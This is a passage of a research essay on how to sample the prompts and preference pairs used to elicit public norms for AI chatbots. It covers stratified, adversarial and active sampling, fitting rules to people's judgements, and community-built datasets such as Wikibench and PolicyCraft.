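Simonsohn illustrates this with a study of whether it is more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if they did it on purpose. Participants judged 20 pairs of short stories. The average ratings were 2.55 and 3.20, a clear difference in the predicted direction, but nearly half of the pairs didn't show it. The largest difference came from a pair about a man who cut himself either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal his secret to get him help rather than to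 punish a misdeed.

Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In another study that Simonsohn re-analysed, participants chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, they chose Black partners about equally often in an expansive pose (23%) and a constricted one (22%). But the pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners. Participants chose one man 13% of the time in the expansive pose and 47% of the time in the constricted one.

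Developers should adopt this kind of reporting. If people want a warning in nine medical conversations and strongly object to it in the tenth, the tenth may be an exception that can't be seen in the average. Ten examples are enough to find some exceptions, but not to establish how common they are. If 26% of all cases were exceptions, ten randomly chosen cases would have about a 5% chance of including none. With 100 randomly chosen cases, the chance of including none would be about the same if roughly 3% of all cases were exceptions.

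The number of examples a developer needs depends on the claim they want to make. A few carefully chosen examples can show why people object to a response. Estimating how often people would object across all medical conversations requires many examples and some random selection.

### What the main AI studies can support

The table shows how many people and examples some of the main AI studies used.

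| Study | People | Examples | What the results can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 | 3 situations, one per person | What people value in those situations |
| STELA | 44 | A few conversations per community | Rules worth considering, but not how widely people hold them |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 prompts, all seen by everyone | How perceived harm varies across prompts built to span a wide range |
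| DICES, smaller sample | 104 | 350 conversations, all seen by everyone | How people split on each of those conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues' main survey | 15,000 | 60 prompts, 20 per person | How countries compare on those prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 2,582 prompts with at least ten judges each, plus many with fewer | Preferences on mostly everyday, non-political prompts |
| CoVal | About 1,000 | 986 prompts, up to 20 per person | Averages over contested prompts derived from the Model Spec |
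| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations, about six per person | Averages over subjects that participants chose, but not how people split on any one conversation |

The number of people in a survey is a poor guide to how far its results generalise. If all the variances are again 1, an average over Zhang and colleagues' 15,000 people and 60 prompts has a standard error of 0.13, the same as an average over the 100 people and 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Zhang and colleagues' survey is still much better for comparing countries, its main purpose, because people in every country saw prompts from the same set.

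CoVal has a much better balance of people and prompts, and the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.05. But that figure applies to prompts that a model would generate from the twelve principles OpenAI chose. Hitzig and colleagues think a study of this size can reveal patterns worth noticing, but can't show with much confidence what the wider public would say.

The number of conversations matters least in STELA, the study by Bergman and colleagues. Its themes were fixed in advance, as Soni and colleagues note, so more conversations of the same kind would mainly have produced more rules on those themes. Still, a single conversation can be enough for a focus group to discover a norm that nobody had considered.

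Anyone who repeats one of these studies should consider changing the examples. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. If OpenAI showed the same 986 prompts to another 1,000 people and got the same results, it would learn that the first group of people was not unusual, but nothing new about whether the prompts were unusual.

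### From judgements to a written rule

Developers usually want a rule that covers new cases, and any set of judgements fits more than one. Suppose, in an invented study, participants say whether a chatbot should recommend a professional in four conversations. They all agree, and two researchers each write a rule that fits every answer:

- **Subject rule:** recommend a professional if the question is about medicine or law.
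- **Stakes rule:** recommend a professional if a mistake could do serious damage that is hard to undo.

| The user asks about | Participants' answer | Subject rule | Stakes rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain that started an hour ago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The deadline for contesting a will | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting coffee out of a shirt | No | No | No |
| Choosing a book for a train journey | No | No | No |
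| Knocking down a kitchen wall | Not asked | No | Yes |
| How long a cold usually lasts | Not asked | Yes | No |

A chatbot that follows the subject rule will tell someone how to knock down the wall without suggesting that they check whether it holds up the house. A chatbot that follows the stakes rule will suggest asking an expert about the wall, but will answer the question about the cold without sending the user to a doctor.

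To choose a rule, the researchers need to ask about cases where the rules give different answers, such as walls and colds. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, since everyone already agrees, and neither would asking another thousand questions about chest pain and coffee stains.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of features. If four yes-or-no features of a request might matter, there are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of request and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, each giving a yes or no for every kind. If participants have judged ten of the kinds, six remain open, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit every judgement. Most of these are too arbitrary for anyone to propose, but researchers who exclude them are relying on their own sense of what a reasonable rule looks like, not on the judgements alone.

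One prompt in CoVal asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and the core criteria call for a neutral tone with no praise or condemnation. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued, and the criteria call for the chatbot to challenge the stereotype. Perhaps people want the chatbot to be neutral about the customs of other cultures. Or perhaps they want it to be neutral whenever the user is only seeking information, and to challenge users who plan to treat someone unfairly.

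These two explanations lead to different answers if a man in Senegal asks how to marry a second wife without telling his first, or if a student asks for research on whether women lead more emotionally than men.

Asking people for reasons rules out some explanations for their preferences. Hitzig and colleagues compare two OpenAI models' replies to a parent who wants to talk to a child about their beliefs on being gay. If researchers knew only that people preferred one model's replies, they could attribute the preference to length, nuance, specificity or confidence. The core criteria, that a reply should encourage the parent to express unconditional love and provide a short script, are more informative. But participants wrote and rated criteria for this conversation, so researchers still have to guess whether people would want a script for a parent who has found drugs in a child's room.

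A developer could avoid choosing between rules by writing a vague one, such as "be respectful and responsible". That rule fits every judgement in CoVal but gives no definite answer in a new case. Konya and colleagues object to a principle under which a model picks the response with "the most good qualities", because deciding which response that is requires a further value judgement. Whoever applies the principle therefore takes over some of the public's power to set norms. Konya and colleagues find that precise rules are easier to apply objectively and have more predictable effects on a model. But a precise rule may commit the chatbot to an answer about kitchen walls that no participant gave.

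Developers can test a precise rule on cases that weren't used to write it. They could set aside a fifth of the prompts, write rules from the rest, and check how often the rules predict people's judgements of the prompts they set aside. CoVal's follow-up didn't test rules this way, because it used no new prompts.

A harder test would set aside whole subjects, for example by using rules from medical and legal prompts to predict people's judgements about home repairs. If the rules predicted these almost as well as judgements of new medical prompts, the developer would have good reason to apply them to other subjects too. If they did much worse, the developer should apply them only to medicine and law until people have judged examples from other subjects.

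## Ways to sample examples, and what each one corrects

Better sampling can fix some of the problems with examples, but no method fixes them all. The table shows how the main methods deal with the three effects from the first section: gaps in coverage, an unrealistic mix of cases (weighting), and judgements that shift with the surrounding examples (context).

| Method | Coverage | Weighting | Context | Main cost |
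| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratified sampling with reweighting | Helps for kinds of case on the list | Corrects it | No help | A less precise average |
| Adversarial sampling | Finds exceptions | Makes it worse | May make it worse | Misleading averages |
| Active selection of pairs | Little help | Makes it worse unless corrected | May make it worse | Computing time |
| Participant-written prompts | Helps for whatever people think of | No help | No help | A second round of judging |
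| Community-curated examples | Helps for whatever members come across | No help | Helps if members judge cases during their normal work | Members' time |
| Random assignment of examples | No help | No help | Helps to detect it | A larger pool of examples |
| Held-out examples | Reveals gaps | No help | No help | Fewer examples for writing rules |

These methods mostly concern prompts. Researchers can combine any of them with negatively correlated sampling, which widens the range of responses.

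### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling is the standard way to include enough rare cases without letting them distort the average. In the first section's example, 95% of real requests are everyday ones, where 20% of people want a warning, and 5% are risky ones, where 90% do. A researcher who can afford 300 prompts would proceed as follows:

1. **List the kinds of case.** Here there are only two, everyday and risky. A real study might also divide requests by subject or language.
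2. **Set a number for each.** The researcher takes 150 of each kind.
3. **Record every example's chance of selection.** If the prompts come from a log of a million requests, 950,000 are everyday ones, and each has a chance of 150 in 950,000, or about 1 in 6,333. Each of the 50,000 risky ones has a chance of 1 in 333.
4. **Reweight.** Each example gets a weight in proportion to the inverse of its chance. An everyday prompt stands for 6,333 requests and a risky one for 333, so the everyday prompt counts 19 times as much. If the weights average 1, they are 1.9 and 0.1.

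The weighted average is then

(150 × 1.9 × 20% + 150 × 0.1 × 90%) / 300 = 23.5%

This is the correct figure for real use. Without the weights, it would be 55%.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that weights like these remove the bias from uneven selection but add variance. Statisticians often express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample = (Σw)² / Σw² = 300² / (150 × 1.9² + 150 × 0.1²) ≈ 166

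So if judgements vary equally within both kinds of case, the 300 prompts estimate the overall average about as precisely as 166 prompts in the true proportions would. That sounds like a heavy price, but the researcher gets something for it. Suppose support for a warning varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each kind, and enough people judge each prompt that differences between people hardly matter. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then as follows:

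| How the researcher picks 300 prompts | Everyday requests | Risky requests | All real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random (about 285 everyday, 15 risky) | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 150 of each, then reweighted | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The estimate for risky requests becomes more than three times as precise, while the overall average becomes only slightly less precise. This trade-off is worthwhile for a developer who mainly wants to know when a chatbot should warn people.

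Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that had no chance of selection, because the study has no judgements of it to weight and the weight, the inverse of a zero chance, is undefined. If 3% of requests come from children and the study includes none of them, the overall average can be wrong by at most 3 points. Because that error is so small, a reader could easily miss that the study has no data on the norms people hold for children's requests.

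Reweighting also doesn't remove context effects. If seeing so many risky requests raised support for a warning on everyday ones from 20% to 30%, the reweighted average would be 33%.

The calculation also depends on sorting the log correctly. If a classifier labels a risky request "everyday", that request gets 19 times the weight it should have. When the shares are roughly right, though, the correction can matter a great deal. In the study of imaginary politicians, de la Cuesta and colleagues reached a different conclusion about women running for Congress just by using a realistic mix of candidates.

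### Adversarial sampling

In adversarial sampling, researchers pick cases where they expect people to disagree, or where they expect a model or a rule to fail. They might ask a small panel to judge a large pool of cases and keep those the panel disagrees on, or have a language model predict which cases will lead to disagreement or failure.

Suppose a developer has written a rule for when a chatbot should give warnings, and has 1,000 cases to try it on. If people judged all of them, they would reject the rule's answer in 40, but the developer can only have 100 judged. A random sample of 100 would contain about four of those 40. If a model instead picks the 100 cases where people seem most likely to reject the rule's answer, and is fairly good at this, the developer might find 30.

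Thirty exceptions are much more useful than four for improving the rule. But if the developer reported that people reject the rule 30% of the time, that would be wrong, because the true figure is 4%. Weights alone can't correct this, because the other 900 cases had no chance of selection. The developer would also have to ask about a random sample of those 900, of which about 1.1% are exceptions. The estimate would then be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1.1%, or about 4%. It would still be rough, because a random sample of 100 from the 900 would contain only about one exception.

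*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) describes a more flexible approach, in which an algorithm selects informative examples more often and uses weights to correct for the resulting bias. Very small chances of selection are dangerous here, because a case selected with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as much as 1,000 cases that were certain to be included, and may decide the result by itself.

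Researchers don't always need to remove the bias that active learning introduces. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that it can help a large neural network trained on relatively little data do better on new examples. So a developer might leave the bias in when training a model but remove it when reporting what the public wants.

There is some direct evidence that adversarial cases help people find faults in rules. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps online communities write instructions for their own bots. A language model checks the instructions for wording that is vague, too narrow, or likely to have bad side effects. It then writes a message to the bot that would expose the problem, and the community sees how the bot replies. For example, a list of banned words might lead the bot to scold someone who used one innocently.

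In a test of the method, 90 people each read one of nine sets of instructions, along with five of these adversarial cases and five ordinary test cases. They agreed more strongly that the adversarial cases revealed ways to improve the instructions (an average rating of 4.1, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary cases) and that people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9, compared with 3.2). Most also picked the adversarial set as more revealing, without knowing which set was which. The test didn't measure whether people then wrote better instructions. But when 31 members of six communities on Discord, a chat platform, used the system for five days, they were more likely to revise their instructions in response to the adversarial cases.

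### Active selection of preference pairs

Active selection applies a similar idea to training data. After each batch of judgements, an algorithm chooses which responses people should compare next. Liu and colleagues describe this as a sequential design problem, in which each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible within a limited budget.

One approach is to ask about near-ties, which are pairs of responses with similar scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, if p is the chance that someone prefers response A, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two scores. That is 0.25 when the scores are equal, about 0.10 when they are two points apart, and less than 0.02 at four points. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its algorithms on the intuition that near-ties are more informative and reports consistent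 improvements over earlier methods.

Results from actual training conflict over which pairs to keep. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs in which a model's implicit reward favoured the preferred response least. In more than two-thirds of their tests, this beat training on all the data. But Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed the hardest pairs, those with the highest loss. These made up half of one dataset, and win rates on a standard test rose by 9–16%. In this kind of training, a small reward gap means a high loss, so the first team kept much the same kind of pair that the second removed.

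Wrong labels don't seem to explain why hard pairs hurt performance, since performance still fell when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. The best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest pairs, depended on the size of the model. It was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. If so, there may be no set of pairs that is best for every model.

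All three of these 2025 papers selected from pairs that already had labels, which saves training time but not the work of judging the pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs before labelling them. For each prompt, 30 models wrote responses, an algorithm picked two, and an AI judge decided which was better. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a chatbot (averaged over four tests) and a reward model.

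| How the algorithm picked each pair | Gain for the chatbot | Gain for the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair it was least certain about | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that both seemed good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that seemed good and one that seemed bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Picking the least certain pair produced a worse chatbot than picking at random. The two methods that selected for a large gap did best on both measures, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 random ones.

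Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found less benefit from active selection. Their algorithm first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gaps. It gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. Large gaps may have been much more useful to Melikidze and colleagues because they had 30 models of very different quality to choose from, whereas Lee and colleagues took their pairs from the model being trained.

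Both 2026 experiments used AI judges and models of no more than about 8 billion parameters, so neither shows how well active selection works with people or with the largest models. They also measured the trained model's performance, and pairs that are good for training can reveal little about norms. A pair with a large gap, for example, gives a clear training signal but is usually an easy case, so a developer learns little about norms from it.

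The work closest to norms is *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which considers studies where people make moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Active selection assumes that people's views are stable and don't depend on question order, that the algorithm's model of how people decide is roughly right, and that the answers aren't too noisy. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violated each assumption.

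When the violations were mild, active selection usually still beat random questions. It did no better, and sometimes worse, when a simulated person changed their mind completely partway through and the cases had many features. It also lost its advantage when the algorithm's model of the person was badly wrong. Because the people were simulated, these results don't show how often the assumptions fail in practice, but the evidence on order effects is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Active selection also makes order effects harder to detect, since each person's answers determine what they see next.

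Random selection within each kind of case is therefore a sensible default for eliciting norms. Researchers who want to try active selection could use it to choose some of the examples and check whether those reveal disagreements that the randomly selected ones missed.

### A representative core with a quota of hard cases

A researcher with 300 prompts could draw 200 at random from real use and choose 100 hard ones. The researcher would then estimate averages from the random prompts and look for exceptions and disputes in the hard ones. Under the same assumptions as before, basing the average on 200 prompts instead of 300 raises its standard error from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

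The main advantage of this design is that the hard cases don't need weights. If a red-teamer tricks a chatbot into explaining how to forge a prescription, nobody knows how likely that conversation was to enter the study. That would be a serious problem in a stratified sample, but it doesn't matter here as long as the researcher keeps the hard cases out of the averages.

To limit context effects, each participant should see only one of the two parts. Within each part, a computer should assign examples to participants at random. Otherwise, one group might get most of the medical prompts, and the researcher could mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between groups.

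Random assignment also means that people judge the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts, which allows an easy check for context effects. The check is weak, however, because the mix of prompts doesn't vary much by chance. If half the prompts in a pool are risky and each person sees 20, about 96% of people will see between 6 and 14 risky ones. To measure context effects properly, researchers have to vary the mix on purpose, as in the shared-item experiment.

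### Examples from participants and communities

Participants can fill some of the gaps in a researcher's list by writing prompts themselves, but usually only one person then judges the responses to each prompt. A second round of judging would solve this. If 1,000 people each write two prompts, the researcher can draw 200 of the 2,000 at random and have ten participants judge the responses to each, which adds an average of two judgements per person. The results would show how people split on issues that other participants raised, but not how often those issues come up in real use.

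People can also write cases and rules together. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two university courses where students had to agree on rules for using generative AI in coursework. Students described specific uses, such as asking a chatbot to fix the grammar in an essay, and voted on whether to allow each one, regardless of the current rules. They then proposed and revised rules to match. This helped them tell whether they disagreed about a case or only about the wording of a rule. Their rules won more support than rules from students whose system didn't guide them to use cases, and the courses adopted them after some refinement. These rules were for students, not an AI system, but a developer could use the same procedure to write rules for AI.

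The most detailed example of a community choosing its own cases comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers patrol recent edits for vandalism and AI models help by flagging suspicious ones. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 of these volunteers a tool for building a dataset to test such models. While patrolling, a volunteer could add any edit to the dataset and label it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. Others could add their own labels, discuss the edit, and change a shared label meant to reflect the consensus.

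In about a week, the volunteers collected 757 edits. Their local knowledge was useful. One participant saw nothing wrong with an added photo of a Southeast Asian coffee until a volunteer from Singapore pointed out that it included a company's logo and broke copyright. The volunteers also did things nobody had asked them to do. When they found they disagreed about what "damaging" meant, they wrote a new definition that excluded edits that make an article neither better nor worse. They also removed edits that only administrators could see, so that the whole dataset would be public.

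The newer model's developers reported that it beat the older one in almost every scenario, but it did worse on the volunteers' data. The older model had about an 84% chance of giving a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher risk score than a harmless one, compared with 79% for the newer model. The newer model had learnt from which edits other users had reversed, but people reverse edits for many reasons. In one case, it flagged a user's attempt to remove vandalism.

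The volunteers added a warning to the dataset that it "is not a representative sample" of edits to English Wikipedia. By their own labels, 61% of the edits were damaging, because patrollers go looking for damage. This imbalance can't by itself explain why the older model won, since the measure compares damaging edits with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each. But patrollers may have picked unusual edits of both kinds, and a random sample might have given a different result.

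Kuo and colleagues suggest that the tool could occasionally show volunteers edits they wouldn't otherwise see. If it drew those edits at random, they would form a representative core, and the volunteers' own choices would be the hard cases. A developer could similarly let chatbot users flag any reply they think matters, and sometimes ask them about a randomly chosen reply.

### Held-out examples

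The held-out examples used to test a rule should be a random sample of the cases it will govern, even when its writers worked mostly from hard cases. A rule tested only on red-teaming examples could pass and still fail in ordinary use.

The held-out set doesn't have to be very large. If a rule matches the majority's judgement on 180 of 200 held-out prompts, the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate of agreement is between about 86% and 94%. But once the people who wrote the rule have seen where it failed and changed it to fit those prompts, they need new examples to test the new version fairly.

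### Frequency, severity, and the people affected

Reweighting requires a target mix of cases, and statistical methods can't determine which mix to use. De la Cuesta and colleagues compare choosing this mix to choosing which population a survey is about. For AI norms, there are at least three serious candidates.

**Sampling by frequency** counts every request equally. Developers can measure frequency from logs, and nobody has to decide which requests are important. This method also gives weight to small annoyances that happen millions of times a day. But serious cases are so rare that they barely affect the average.

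**Severity.** Each request counts in proportion to how much harm a bad answer could do. A needless warning costs the reader a few seconds, while a missing one could cost someone their life, so it seems wrong to count them equally. In the warning example, suppose a risky request matters c times as much as an everyday one. Average support for a warning is then

(0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × c × 90%) / (0.95 + 0.05 × c)

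A majority favors warnings once c is above about 14. When c is 19, support is 55%, the same as in the unweighted half-and-half sample. So a researcher who averages over equal numbers of everyday and risky prompts has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that a risky prompt matters 19 times as much as an everyday one.

Someone has to choose c, and a developer who wants a particular answer can usually find a value that produces it. Asking the public to rate how severe each case is doesn't fully solve this, because the ratings may also depend on which other cases people have seen.

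**The people affected.** This method gives more weight to cases that mainly concern people whose views would otherwise have little effect on the average. For example, describing images to blind users is a tiny part of all chatbot use but a large part of theirs. If cases were weighted by frequency, sighted people would largely decide how chatbots should do it. But it is often unclear who is affected. When someone asks a chatbot to help write a scam email, the person with the most at stake is the victim, who isn't in the conversation and may never have used a chatbot.

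The choice matters less if the chatbot can tell the kinds of case apart and treat them differently. The developer should therefore look for a rule that separates the cases before arguing about how to average them. The developer still needs weights when no such rule works, or when deciding which failures to fix first.

### Who should choose the examples

Developers have a good claim to choose the examples. They know how people misuse their systems, they can see the logs, and they are responsible for what the model does. But they also have an interest in which questions come up. A company that sells a chatbot as a companion may be reluctant to ask whether the chatbot should encourage users to spend time with their friends instead.

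One reason to let the affected people choose the examples is their knowledge, as the coffee photo shows. Another is legitimacy. In the PolicyCraft study, Kuo and colleagues quote the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should be able to take part in changing them. They have less say in the rules if someone else has already chosen which cases the rules are about. But a community of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a company. Twelve experienced patrollers don't represent everyone who edits Wikipedia, let alone its readers, and people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer.

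Algorithms can choose the annotators as well as the examples. Liu and colleagues describe methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is and send each comparison to the one whose answer should be most useful. This makes sense when the question has a correct answer. But when the question is about norms, annotators with unusual views can look just like careless ones, and dropping them would make the public seem more united than it is.

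The people affected could reasonably help decide which kinds of case to include and how much each should count, while researchers draw the examples at random within each kind. The developer can add cases that outsiders wouldn't know about, but shouldn't be able to remove any without giving a reason. The developer should also publish the judgements separately for each kind of case, along with how common that kind is, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own and see whether the norm still has the most support.
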